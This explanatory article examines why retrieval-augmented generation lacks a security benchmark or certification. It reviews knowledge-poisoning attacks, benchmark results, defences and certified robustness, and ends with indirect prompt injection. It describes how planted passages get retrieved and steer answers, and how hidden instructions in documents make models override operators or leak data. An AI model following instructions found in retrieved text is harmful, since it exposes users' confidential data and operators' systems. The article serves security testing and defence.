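# Why retrieval-augmented generation has no common security benchmark or certification, and what one would have to measure

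## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it can be attacked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents it was not trained on. When a user asks a question, software searches a document store (an indexed collection, also called a knowledge base or corpus), selects a few passages and adds them to the model's prompt alongside the question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the technique in 2020. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto industry standard for user-facing language applications, since a company can add its own data without retraining a model.

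An outsider who can get text into the store can influence the answers other people receive, and one who can only ask questions may still extract text the owner meant to keep private. Researchers have built tests for these attacks, and public bodies have written guides and lists of controls, but no test has become the standard that RAG systems must pass.

Suppose an accounting firm runs an assistant for two clients, Client A and Client B. The firm keeps both clients' ledgers, contracts and correspondence in one document store, split into 1,000 chunks. A chunk is a passage that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. The firm's accountants may ask about both clients, but each client's staff may ask only about that client. For questions about current tax rules, the assistant also fetches public web pages.

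The accounting firm is hypothetical, but its settings are ordinary. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Retrieval*, the default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) and overlaps its neighbour by 400. Each chunk therefore adds about 400 tokens of new text, so 1,000 chunks hold about 400,000, or roughly 1,000 pages by the ratio in Anthropic's post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. When Claude 3 was its current model family, Anthropic advised skipping retrieval for collections under 500 pages and pasting the whole collection into the prompt. The firm's store is too large for that advice to apply, and pasting it in would also put Client B's contracts in the prompt every time somebody at Client A asked a question.

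### From document to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a RAG system into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and response and remediation.

External sources are where the text comes from. The accounting firm writes a little of it, but most comes from its clients, their suppliers and banks, and the publishers of the web pages.

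During ingestion, software extracts the text, cuts it into chunks and passes each chunk to an embedding model. The model returns an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. (OpenAI's *file search* uses 256 numbers per chunk by default.) Chunks can lose context when they are separated from the rest of the document. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing which states only that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter, without identifying the company or the quarter. In the accounting firm's store, such a chunk could belong to either client, so the system needs to label every chunk with the client it belongs to.

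At question time the embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and the system looks for the nearest chunks. They need not share any words with it. OpenAI's documentation compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared words and 65% on meaning, the best match of the three. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on meaning. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as a formula:

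$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the stored texts, $E$ turns a text into its embedding, and $\sigma$ scores how close two embeddings are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, which is why this is called top-k retrieval. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 20$, the accounting firm's assistant computes 1,000 scores and keeps 2% of the store. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a text or whether it is true. To be retrieved, a planted text only has to outscore the text that would otherwise have ranked twentieth, and only for the question the attacker is targeting.

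Commercial products add more steps to this core. Keyword search catches exact strings that embeddings tend to miss, such as an invoice number. Developers can also filter files by an attribute before the system compares meaning; for the accounting firm, the obvious attribute is the client's name. Another model, called a reranker, can then score a longer list of candidates against the question. In its tests, Anthropic retrieved 150 chunks and kept the best 20.

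In context assembly, the software combines the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the user's question into the final prompt. In generation, the model replies to that prompt. Tran and colleagues write generation as $y = F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D}), P)$, where $P$ is the instructions, $F$ the model and $y$ the answer. The retrieved text is an input to $F$, just as the question and the instructions are, so attackers can target the system through it.

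Response and remediation covers delivering the answer and making repairs after a bad one, such as finding and removing the passages that led to it. OpenAI warns developers that search results may still include content from a removed file for a short time.

### Who can write, ask and read

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, single out two trust boundaries, points where text from a less trusted place enters a more trusted one. Text crosses the first when outside documents enter the store, where they can persist, and the second when retrieved passages enter the prompt.

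More people can write to the accounting firm's document store than one might expect. Client A's bookkeeper uploads files as part of the job, so a supplier can get text into the store by sending Client A an invoice containing a paragraph that nobody reads. Ammann and colleagues point out that an attacker can also change a page that the system scrapes, without touching the store, so anyone who runs a website about tax rates may have some influence over the assistant.

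Any user can query the system. A missing filter may be enough for an answer to Client A to draw on Client B's documents, without any tampering. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. An attacker who steals only the numerical embeddings can use an embedding inversion attack to reconstruct text from them. Ammann and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the original data.

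Arzanipour and colleagues, in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), classify attackers by their access to the system and their prior knowledge of its documents. A black-box attacker can only send questions and observe the answers, while a white-box attacker has at least partial access to the internals, such as the retriever's weights, the embeddings or the model's parameters. Either kind may also know some of the documents beforehand. A system could resist a stranger who can only ask questions but fail against a former employee who remembers how the files are worded, so a test score is of little use without a description of the attacker.

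Xu and colleagues classify the attacker's goals by the three classical security properties. Integrity fails when the system produces, retrieves or acts on content the attacker chose, as when the assistant quotes a false depreciation rate. Availability fails when the system refuses or is unable to answer legitimate questions, for example because a planted document makes it decline every question about Client A's payroll. Confidentiality fails when somebody infers or extracts protected text, such as the terms of Client B's bank loan. The survey also distinguishes four attack surfaces by where in the pipeline the attacker first acts.

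| Attack surface | What the attacker does | At the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | Plants content before retrieval | A supplier's invoice carries a false statement about a tax deadline |
| Retrieval manipulation | Alters the query, the ranking or the search model | A tampered browser extension adds characters to an accountant's question, and the search returns the wrong contract |
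| Exploitation of retrieved context | Puts instructions into text that reaches the prompt | A fetched web page tells the model to recommend a particular tax adviser |
| Extraction of private knowledge | Asks probing questions | A user at Client A tries to find out whether Client B's file holds an insolvency notice |

Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 fall under poisoning, 16 under extraction, 5 under retrieval manipulation and one under exploitation of retrieved context. The last count is so low because papers on hidden instructions often begin with planting a document, and the survey classifies those under poisoning because planting comes first. A tester who used these counts to judge where the danger lies would wrongly neglect hidden instructions.

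Researchers do not agree on the list of attack surfaces either. Nouyep and colleagues count eight, four of which apply only to systems with extra parts: a knowledge graph, images or other non-text material, a conversational memory, or an agent that coordinates several steps. The four that apply to a plain text assistant are documents, queries, the retriever and the generator, and these differ from the four in the survey by Xu and colleagues. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has three classes, one each for building the database, the retriever and the generator. Tran and colleagues sort attacks by objective instead, and include fairness alongside accuracy and privacy. A buyer therefore needs to know which list a vendor used when the vendor claims that a test covers every attack surface.

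### Fixed targets and aggregate effects

For all four surfaces, a tester also has to establish whether the attacker knows the target questions or records in advance before deciding what to count. In a fixed-target attack, the attacker does. For example, the attacker may want the assistant to give a wrong answer to one question about Client A's VAT return, or may want to work out from its answers whether a particular letter is in Client B's file, which is called membership inference. The tester can check each such attack by seeing whether the answer changed or the guess was right.

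An aggregate attack targets questions that nobody has asked yet, or records that the attacker does not know exist. The attacker might plant text to bias every future answer about Client B's solvency, or send many questions to recover as many of the 1,000 chunks as possible. One answer cannot show whether such an attack worked, so the tester has to measure either how often it succeeds across a range of questions, or what share of the store it recovers and how many questions that takes. For example, an attack might recover 300 chunks with 500 questions. Xu and colleagues collected 64 published attack papers and classed 31 as aggregate, so a test limited to fixed targets would leave out nearly half of them.

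The more familiar terms "targeted" and "untargeted" do not exactly match this distinction. Xu and colleagues classify an attack on all future questions about one chosen topic as aggregate, because the attacker does not know the questions. Tran and colleagues might well call the same attack targeted, since they describe targeted attacks as aimed at a designated set of queries under related topics.

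### Which risks belong to RAG

Language models have many weaknesses even without retrieved documents, and a RAG test that covered them all would mostly measure the model. Xu and colleagues therefore count a risk as a RAG risk only if external knowledge carries the threat, opens an entry point that prompt-only use lacks, or materially worsens the threat by making it last longer, transfer more easily or spread further.

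The rule excludes a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training) that one of Client A's staff types into the chat window, but it covers the same words on a fetched web page. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as particularly relevant to RAG because the instruction arrives through retrieval rather than through the user's question. The rule also excludes text that a model recites from its training data, and wrong answers caused by clumsy chunking without an attacker, which are an ordinary quality problem.

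The rule's weak point is that it sets no threshold for "materially". Nouyep and colleagues cite an experiment in which retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the documents were safe and no attacker had tampered with them. It seems right to count this as a RAG risk, but reasonable testers could draw the line elsewhere and report different totals for the same system. The rule is clearer about what does not count as evidence. A good score on typed jailbreaks is not evidence that the store resists poisoning, and a detector for hidden instructions does not by itself prevent the extraction of private text.

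### Benchmark, standard and certification

A benchmark is a repeatable test with scores. If the accounting firm were choosing between two assistants, a benchmark might show that, under the same conditions, planted documents changed 12 answers out of 100 in one product and 30 in the other (the numbers are made up). It would not show how either product behaves with the firm's own files and permission settings, or against an attack that the test left out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, that automated benchmarks cannot meet all evaluation objectives. NIST also warns that claims about AI systems' capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured.

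A standard is an agreed document of requirements or methods. An early definition by the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (1976), requires the consensus or general approval of all affected interests, and approval by a recognised body. By that definition, even a good list of requirements from one vendor or research group is not yet a standard. A standard for RAG might require that a removed document stop influencing answers within an hour. The accounting firm would then know what to write into its contract, but not whether either product complies.

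Certification is a third party's attestation that a product, service or organisation meets specified requirements. The firm would rely on that third party instead of the vendor, but only for those requirements. The international vocabulary for such assessments, which the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X reprints in *Attestation*, includes a note that the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), the European Union's Cybersecurity Act, similarly cautions that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee that a product is completely secure.

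What the certifier examined also matters. According to *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality. An auditor can certify how a company manages information security without planting a document in its document store and checking the assistant's answers. To certify that an assistant resists poisoning, the auditor would need a written requirement about poisoning and a test that shows whether the product meets it.

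## Measuring resistance to poisoned documents

Suppose the accounting firm wants a contract clause under which planted documents may change no more than 5% of the assistant's answers. To check compliance, a tester would pose as a dishonest supplier, upload an invoice with a false VAT deadline, ask the assistant about the deadline, and repeat this with other questions and falsehoods. Whether the product passes will depend on how many documents the tester plants, what the tester knows when writing them, what else is in the store, and what counts as a changed answer. Published tests differ on these points, and in one case changing a single setting moved an attack's success rate from 0% to 97%.

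### Retrieval and steering

A planted passage produces the attacker's answer only if the search retrieves it for the target question and the model then follows it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and note that they can conflict. For example, a passage that just repeats the question will rank near the top of the search results but contains no false answer.

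The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is therefore a product:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{steered} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the search retrieves at least one planted passage for 80% of the target questions, and the model gives the attacker's answer in 70% of those cases, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. This assumes that the model never gives the attacker's answer when no planted passage is retrieved, so testers should drop any question that the system already answers that way before the passages are planted.

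Another assistant might also score 56% because its search retrieves planted passages for 56% of the questions and its model follows them every time. The firm would want to know which of the two it is buying. The retrieval rate depends heavily on the rest of the store, since a planted passage has to outscore the genuine ones. A rate measured on Wikipedia may therefore not hold for 1,000 chunks of ledgers and letters. The steering rate depends more on the model and its instructions, and it can change as soon as the vendor switches models. If the test report gives both rates, a tester can remeasure the steering rate without repeating the search.

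*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tests only retrieval. Its experiments separately vary the content of the planted document, the attacker's knowledge of the question, the number of planted documents and the range of questions they affect. They also record how much legitimate evidence stays in the search results. That matters because a planted passage that fails to steer the model can still push the right passage out of the prompt. The assistant then gives some other wrong answer, or none, which the ASR doesn't count.

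### The PoisonedRAG setup

Much of the later work starts from the setup of Zou and colleagues. They choose a target question and a false answer, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". They then write five passages for that question and add them to the store. One part of each passage is meant to get it retrieved, and another is meant to make the model give the false answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. None of the five older attacks they tested for comparison reached 70%.

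The attacker in this result cannot read the store, query the model or query the search, which restricts him more than the usual black-box setting does. But he knows the target question word for word, whereas a supplier can guess that somebody at Client A will ask about a VAT deadline without knowing how they will phrase it. The attacker can also insert five poisoned passages per question, enough to take every place in a system that retrieves five passages.

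*CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), reduces the number of poisoned passages to one per question. That is closer to what a malicious supplier could do by sending one invoice.

Other researchers changed the route into the store. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, observe that most poisoning studies index whole documents, whereas commercial systems split documents into chunks and often rerank them. Splitting can separate the part of a poisoned document that attracts the search from the part that carries the false answer. To measure the damage they compare the document's best chunk with the document as a whole:

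$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c} s(q, c)}{s(q, D)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $q$ the question, $D$ the poisoned document and $c$ any of its chunks. A signal retention rate (SRR) near 1 means chunking did not weaken the attack. At a chunk size of 128, documents made with PoisonedRAG had a median SRR of 0.319, far below the roughly 0.70 a chunk needed to get past the reranker reliably. Nie and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for chunking, and its median SRR was 0.807.

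A system can look safe because preprocessing split up the text of the tester's attack. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work when the document is too short to trigger preprocessing, and that practitioners who try them on a realistic pipeline may wrongly conclude from the weak results that it is safe. The five PoisonedRAG passages total only hundreds of tokens, so each would fit whole into one of the 800-token chunks that OpenAI uses by default, whereas a ten-page invoice would be split across several. The tester should submit the kind of file that a real attacker would, through the same upload route.

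### The RAG Security Bench

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks and 7 defences on a common benchmark, the RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a chosen false answer, three to make it refuse to answer, and three to make it refuse whenever the question contains a trigger phrase. The benchmark uses five public question-answering datasets, whose stores hold 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and 100 target questions for each category of attack. By default, the system retrieves five texts, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes the answer.

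Each dataset also comes in two expanded variants, which makes ten. The medium variant has 5 added correct texts per target question, and the large variant has 30. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and each begins with the target question so that it ranks high in the search.

The benchmark reports accuracy, ASR and a retrieval score called F1, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that the search retrieves. Several attacks reach an F1 of 1.00 on the HotpotQA dataset, which is possible only if the attacker planted exactly as many texts as the system retrieves, namely five. For those attacks F1 is simply the poisoned share of the five texts in the prompt. (CorruptRAG is among them, so it had five texts per question here and not the single one of its original design.)

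| Attack | Natural Questions: ASR / F1 | Medium expansion: ASR / F1 | Large expansion: ASR / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% / 0.96 | 11% / 0.48 | 3% / 0.19 |
| AGGD (false answer, attacker knows the search model) | 51% / 0.78 | 4% / 0.20 | 0% / 0.07 |
| CorruptRAG-AK (false answer) | 88% / 0.95 | 50% / 0.40 | 20% / 0.17 |
| JamOracle (refusal) | 87% / 0.83 | 5% / 0.25 | 4% / 0.14 |
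| AgentPoison (refusal on a trigger) | 99% / 1.00 | 5% / 0.09 | 3% / 0.00 |

When Zhang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG's original code, its attack success rate (ASR) was 62%, compared with 97% in the PoisonedRAG paper. An F1 of 0.96 means that about 4.8 of the 5 retrieved texts were poisoned, so retrieval worked and the drop came from the texts steering the model's answers less often. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the drop to the model that writes the poisoned texts. When they used GPT-4.1 to write them and left the rest of the system unchanged, the ASR rose to 84%. They could not repeat the original experiment exactly because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, the model it used.

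The retrieval rate in the product formula is the share of questions for which at least one planted text reached the prompt. The benchmark's main results don't include that share, and F1 can't replace it. For example, CorruptRAG-AK on the medium expansion has an F1 of 0.40 and an ASR of 50%, so dividing ASR by F1 would give an impossible steering rate of 125%.

Every attack weakened on the expanded datasets, and most nearly stopped working. PoisonedRAG did worse on both factors: fewer of its texts were retrieved, and those that were had correct texts beside them. CorruptRAG-AK held up best, with an ASR between 47% and 66% on the five medium variants and between 12% and 44% on the large ones. The paper's introduction credits this result to another variant, CorruptRAG-AS, but that variant's ASR fell to 14% on the medium expansion of Natural Questions. The benchmark and CorruptRAG papers share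 five authors. This does not invalidate the result, but it would be good for another group to replicate it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant, correct texts to a store is a simple layer of defence. The expanded stores make this defence look more effective than it would be in practice, because whoever wrote the added texts knew the target questions in advance and put them at the top of each text, as black-box PoisonedRAG does. The accounting firm will not have thirty documents that each open with the question someone later asks about Client A's VAT return. In the original Natural Questions store, most target questions retrieve a single correct text. The firm's store is probably similar, since one letter may be the only source for a loan's interest rate. The high figures in the table's first column are therefore the better guide for the firm.

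The expansions also show that an attack can cause wrong answers that ASR does not count. On the medium expansion of MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing searches, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 30%, and accuracy fell from 97% without an attack to 34%. More than a third of the answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted, and a contract clause based on ASR alone would not cover them.

The swing from 0% to 97% came from a change in how the search compared embeddings. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions when the search used cosine similarity, which depends only on the embeddings' direction. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, which also gives higher scores to embeddings with large values, it succeeded 97% of the time. Attacks were less effective when the target question came at the end of a five-turn dialogue, because the system rewrote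 the question before searching and the planted texts no longer matched it as closely.

These results come from models that are one or more generations old. Zhang and colleagues tried ten models and found all of them vulnerable, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly the most resistant, so steering rates for current products may well be lower. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its price. One attack on one dataset cost about $10 with it and about $390 with GPT-4, or $150 and $5,850 over 15 datasets. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the expansions and many of the poisoned texts, and judged the answers, so any quirk in it could affect several parts of the result.

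### SafeRAG

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) built most of the *SafeRAG* dataset by hand. It has four attack tasks: silver noise (passages that hold only part of the answer), conflict between passages, soft advertising worked into a text, and denial of service. They tested 14 RAG components, including retrievers, filters and language models, and found weaknesses to all four attacks. Even the most obvious attack easily got past existing components.

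Soft advertising is a useful addition because the answer can be correct and still serve the attacker. If the assistant explains the VAT rules accurately but also recommends a particular tax adviser, a test for false answers won't detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues object that SafeRAG does not evaluate the published poisoning techniques thoroughly. The two benchmarks are better seen as complements, since theirs covers more attacks while SafeRAG covers more kinds of harm.

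### Which defences held

The next table gives results for the RAG Security Bench's seven defences on the original Natural Questions. Without any attack, the undefended system answered 82% of the questions in the false-answer set correctly.

| Defence | ASR, PoisonedRAG | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | ASR, JamOracle | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 83% | 97% | 25% |
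| Perplexity filter (removes unnatural text) | 60% | 89% | 88% | 27% |
| Norm filter (removes unusual embeddings) | 61% | 89% | 87% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 0% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 1% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 11% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 68% |

The two filters had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which have the model weigh the retrieved texts against its own knowledge, stopped the JamOracle attack but let most of the false answers through. TrustRAG was the only defence that kept the attack success rate below 10% in every test. It groups the retrieved texts by similarity, discards suspicious groups, and has the model answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

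TrustRAG also reduces utility, meaning how well the system does its ordinary job. Its filter often discarded all five retrieved texts when all five were harmless, and in most settings accuracy was more than 20 points below that of the undefended system without an attack. On the medium expansion of Natural Questions, the undefended system was 87% accurate under the AGGD attack, with an ASR of 4%. Adding TrustRAG lowered the ASR by one point, to 3%, and accuracy by 20 points, to 67%.

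TrustRAG's score may also not carry over to a private document store because the benchmark questions concern public facts. A language model has learned many of these in training, so a defence that discards the documents can often rely on what the model already learned. It can't do this for private facts such as the terms of Client B's bank loan. A test for a private document store should therefore include facts that exist only in that store, which the tester can invent.

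### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

A common way to count successful attacks is to search the answer for the attacker's text. This method wrongly counts a success when the assistant writes that one document gives 31 March as the deadline but that the claim looks unreliable. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much this error matters. They used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and saved four answers per question, one for each combination of a clean or poisoned document store and the defence off or on. They kept everything else the same.

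On HotpotQA with one planted passage, an adapted version of TrustRAG reduced the number of answers that endorsed the attacker's false claim from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model. The number containing the attacker's text stayed at 60 out of 100, because the defence removed the text from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 new failures were. In the other 14, the assistant had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

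The choice of scorer can also reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, text matching counted 46 failures for TrustRAG and 42 for an adaptation of RobustRAG, while the judge counted 7 and 20. The judge's counts are not exact either, because Dahal and Xiong excluded the 9 or 10 HotpotQA answers in each condition that it marked as uncertain. Still, endorsement is much closer to what the firm cares about, and a tester can have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

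Saving four answers per question has another use. Let $P$ be the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer and $J$ the share on which it introduces it. The net benefit is

$$N = P - J$$

and studies that report only prevented attacks leave out $J$. The clean pair of answers shows in addition whether the defence does damage when nobody is attacking.

Planting more passages can make the test harder for one defence and easier for another. One detector in the study caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage, but none with five, when the poison made up most of what the search retrieved. Measured by text matching, TrustRAG left the number of successful attacks unchanged with one planted passage and cut it from 96 to 32 with five. Testing with only one number of planted passages would favour one design or the other, so it makes sense to test several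 numbers.

### Unknown questions and rival attackers

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has picked a specific question to target. Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that Yuyang Gong and colleagues published in 2025, instead shifts the stance of answers across a whole topic. It could make the assistant's answers about Client B's solvency more pessimistic without producing any false statement that a tester could match.

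The tester could write, say, 40 questions about Client B's solvency, hide them from whoever writes the poisoned documents, and score each answer from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). To use invented figures, if the average is +0.2 with the clean document store and −0.3 with the poisoned one, the attack has shifted the stance by half a point. A matching set of questions about Client A would show whether the shift extends beyond Client B.

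Zhang and colleagues left Topic-FlipRAG out of their benchmark because its evaluation depends so closely on the topic. That is a fair reason for one benchmark, but nearly everyone else has left such attacks out too. Xu and colleagues class nearly half of the attack papers as aggregate, but they found that only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers centred on aggregate targets.

Most tests also assume a single attacker. Two lenders might both plant text to make the assistant recommend their loans, a kind of rivalry that the benchmark PoisonArena covers. According to recent benchmarks cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), an ASR measured with one attacker can mislead when several compete, and testers should compare how attacks perform against each other. The attackers compete for the same few places in the prompt, and the assistant can normally give only one of their answers. Suppose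 each lender would succeed 56% of the time alone, but when both attack, one succeeds 30% of the time and the other 35%. Each attack now looks weaker, but the share of manipulated answers has risen to 65%, which is the figure the firm needs in the contract.

### Counting refusals

When an attack targets availability, the tester has to count refusals, but a raw count includes refusals the attack didn't cause. For example, an assistant may refuse because the store doesn't contain the answer, and the accounting firm's assistant is supposed to refuse when somebody at Client A asks about Client B.

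To exclude ordinary refusals, Zhang and colleagues put 500 candidate questions to the clean system, discarded those it answered with "I don't know", and drew 100 from the rest. For trigger attacks, adding the trigger phrase to a question often made even the clean system refuse, so they had to select separate questions for each category of attack. A tester who skipped this step would have attributed refusals to the planted documents when the odd wording had caused them.

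The alternative is to keep every answerable question and compare the assistant's response to each one before and after the attack. Suppose the assistant refuses 4 of 100 answerable questions about Client A's payroll with a clean store, and 31 after the attack, including 3 of the original 4. The attack has caused 28 new refusals among the 96 questions the assistant used to answer, a rate of 29%. Questions the assistant should refuse belong in a separate set, where answering counts as an error.

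Defences also cause refusals. On Natural Questions with cosine similarity, the Phantom attack's texts had an F1 of 0.00, so they practically never reached the prompt, and the undefended system refused nothing. With RobustRAG on, the benchmark records an ASR of 14%, counting refusals as successful attacks, but the defence probably caused those refusals rather than the attack. The four-answer design would identify the cause, because refusals caused by the defence would also appear with the defence on and a clean store.

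### Certified robustness

An attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacks that testers tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer to a given question, whatever text the attacker plants. RobustRAG, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, is the best-known example for RAG. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone, and the system then combines keywords from the separate answers. A poisoned passage can therefore corrupt the answer based on it, but it cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

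A simplified version with votes shows where the guarantee comes from. Let $a$ be the number of passages that yield the correct answer, $b$ the number that yield the most popular wrong one, and $m$ the most passages that the attacker can corrupt. At worst the attacker turns $m$ correct votes into votes for the wrong answer. The correct answer still wins if

$$a - m > b + m, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a - b > 2m$$

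An answer that wins by 7 votes to 2 survives two corrupted passages (5 to 4) but may not survive three (4 to 5). Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that the system answers correctly and for which it can be proved that corrupting $m$ passages would not change the answer. If that share is 60% for $m = 1$, accuracy on the full test set cannot fall below 60% under any attack that corrupts one passage, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

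Xu and colleagues describe RobustRAG's guarantee as one for a fixed question under a bound on corruption, so it holds only while the number of corrupted chunks stays within the limit $m$. In the RAG Security Bench's original Natural Questions test, PoisonedRAG filled about 4.8 of the 5 places, so a certificate that assumes a corrupted minority would not apply. RobustRAG did halve the ASR in that test, from 62% to 31%, but this is a measured result, not a guarantee. To rely on a certificate for $m = 1$, the accounting firm would need its search to admit at most one chunk from any one outside party. Even then, two colluding suppliers could exceed the limit by each getting one corrupted chunk in.

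A model that reads passages in isolation also cannot combine facts from different documents, as it must to answer HotpotQA questions or an accountant's question about whether a payment matches a contract. In Dahal and Xiong's text-matching results, their adaptation of RobustRAG prevented 15 attacks on HotpotQA with one planted passage but introduced 15 failures, whereas on Natural Questions it brought a net reduction of 22 points.

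### What a standard would have to fix

A usable requirement would have to settle at least the insertion budget, the attacker's knowledge, the dataset and the permitted loss of utility. For the accounting firm it might read like this:

- **Insertion budget:** one document and, in a separate run, five, which the tester submits through the normal upload route to a system that retrieves 20 chunks.
- **Attacker's knowledge:** the topic of each question but not its wording, and no access to the store or the search model. A harder run adds knowledge of the defence.
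- **Dataset:** 400 answerable questions, half of them about invented facts that appear only in the test store, most with a single supporting document.
- **Result:** the share of questions for which planted text reaches the prompt, the share of those in which the assistant endorses it, and the induced refusals.
- **Utility:** accuracy on the clean store with the defence on, no more than 3 points below accuracy with it off.

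The numbers are illustrative, and a bank or a hospital would choose others. The number of questions deserves more attention than it usually gets. With 100 questions, the size of the target sets in both the RAG Security Bench and Dahal and Xiong's study, a measured ASR of 56% has a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 65%. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, which would only just meet the firm's 5% clause. If two succeed, the test cannot show that the product meets the clause.

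The hardest item to agree on will be how much the attacker knows. Vendors have reason to prefer an attacker who knows little, and can fairly say that a supplier doesn't know which embedding model the assistant uses. Zou and colleagues argue for including the stronger attacker too, based on the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The principle is convincing where the search model is a public download, as it often is, but less so for the exact wording of future questions, which a supplier cannot look up. A standard could reasonably require results for known and unknown wording side by side.

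## Measuring resistance to instructions hidden in documents

Instead of a false VAT deadline, the dishonest supplier could put an instruction in the invoice for the assistant to do something the accountant never asked for. If the model follows an instruction in retrieved content like this as if it came from the user or operator, the supplier has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The accountant may still get the right deadline, but the assistant may also have copied figures from Client B's loan agreement into a message to an outsider or, if it has the tools, changed a record. A test that only checks whether answers are correct would miss both.

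Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In their demonstration, hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its operator's rules. Xu and colleagues credit them with establishing this way of attacking RAG systems.

### Why a model can obey a document

Retrieved text reaches the model in the same prompt as its real instructions. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) conjecture that instructions hidden in that text work because models cannot reliably tell information from instructions and have not learned to ignore instructions in outside material.

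Some of Yi and colleagues' results support this. Hidden instructions worked best at the end of a document, possibly because training examples usually put the instruction last. GPT-4 obeyed 39% of hidden instructions when summarising texts, where no user request followed the document, but only 15% when answering questions about emails, where the question came last. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Yi and colleagues also tested their own defences with parts removed. Removing the part that marks where outside text begins and ends weakened the defences more than removing the reminder not to obey that text.

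They also found that more capable models were more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64 between general ability and attack success rate (ASR) across 25 models. A model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's instructions well. A low ASR can therefore mean that the model is too weak to carry out the instruction, so the tester needs to measure utility as well.

### Tests that start with the instruction in the prompt

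Yi and colleagues released their benchmark, BIPIA, in December 2023. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising texts. The 250 attacker goals include distracting the model from its task, altering its answer and getting it to promote fake software. Each instruction appears at the beginning, middle or end of a document. Half of the goals are for training defences, and the other half are used in 86,250 test prompts.

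All 25 models tested obeyed some of the hidden instructions. The attack success rate averaged 11.8% and was highest for GPT-4, at 31%. These figures weight each task by its number of prompts, and only 13% of the prompts involve emails. For a firm whose assistant mostly reads letters and invoices, GPT-4's 15% rate on emails is probably a better guide than its overall rate.

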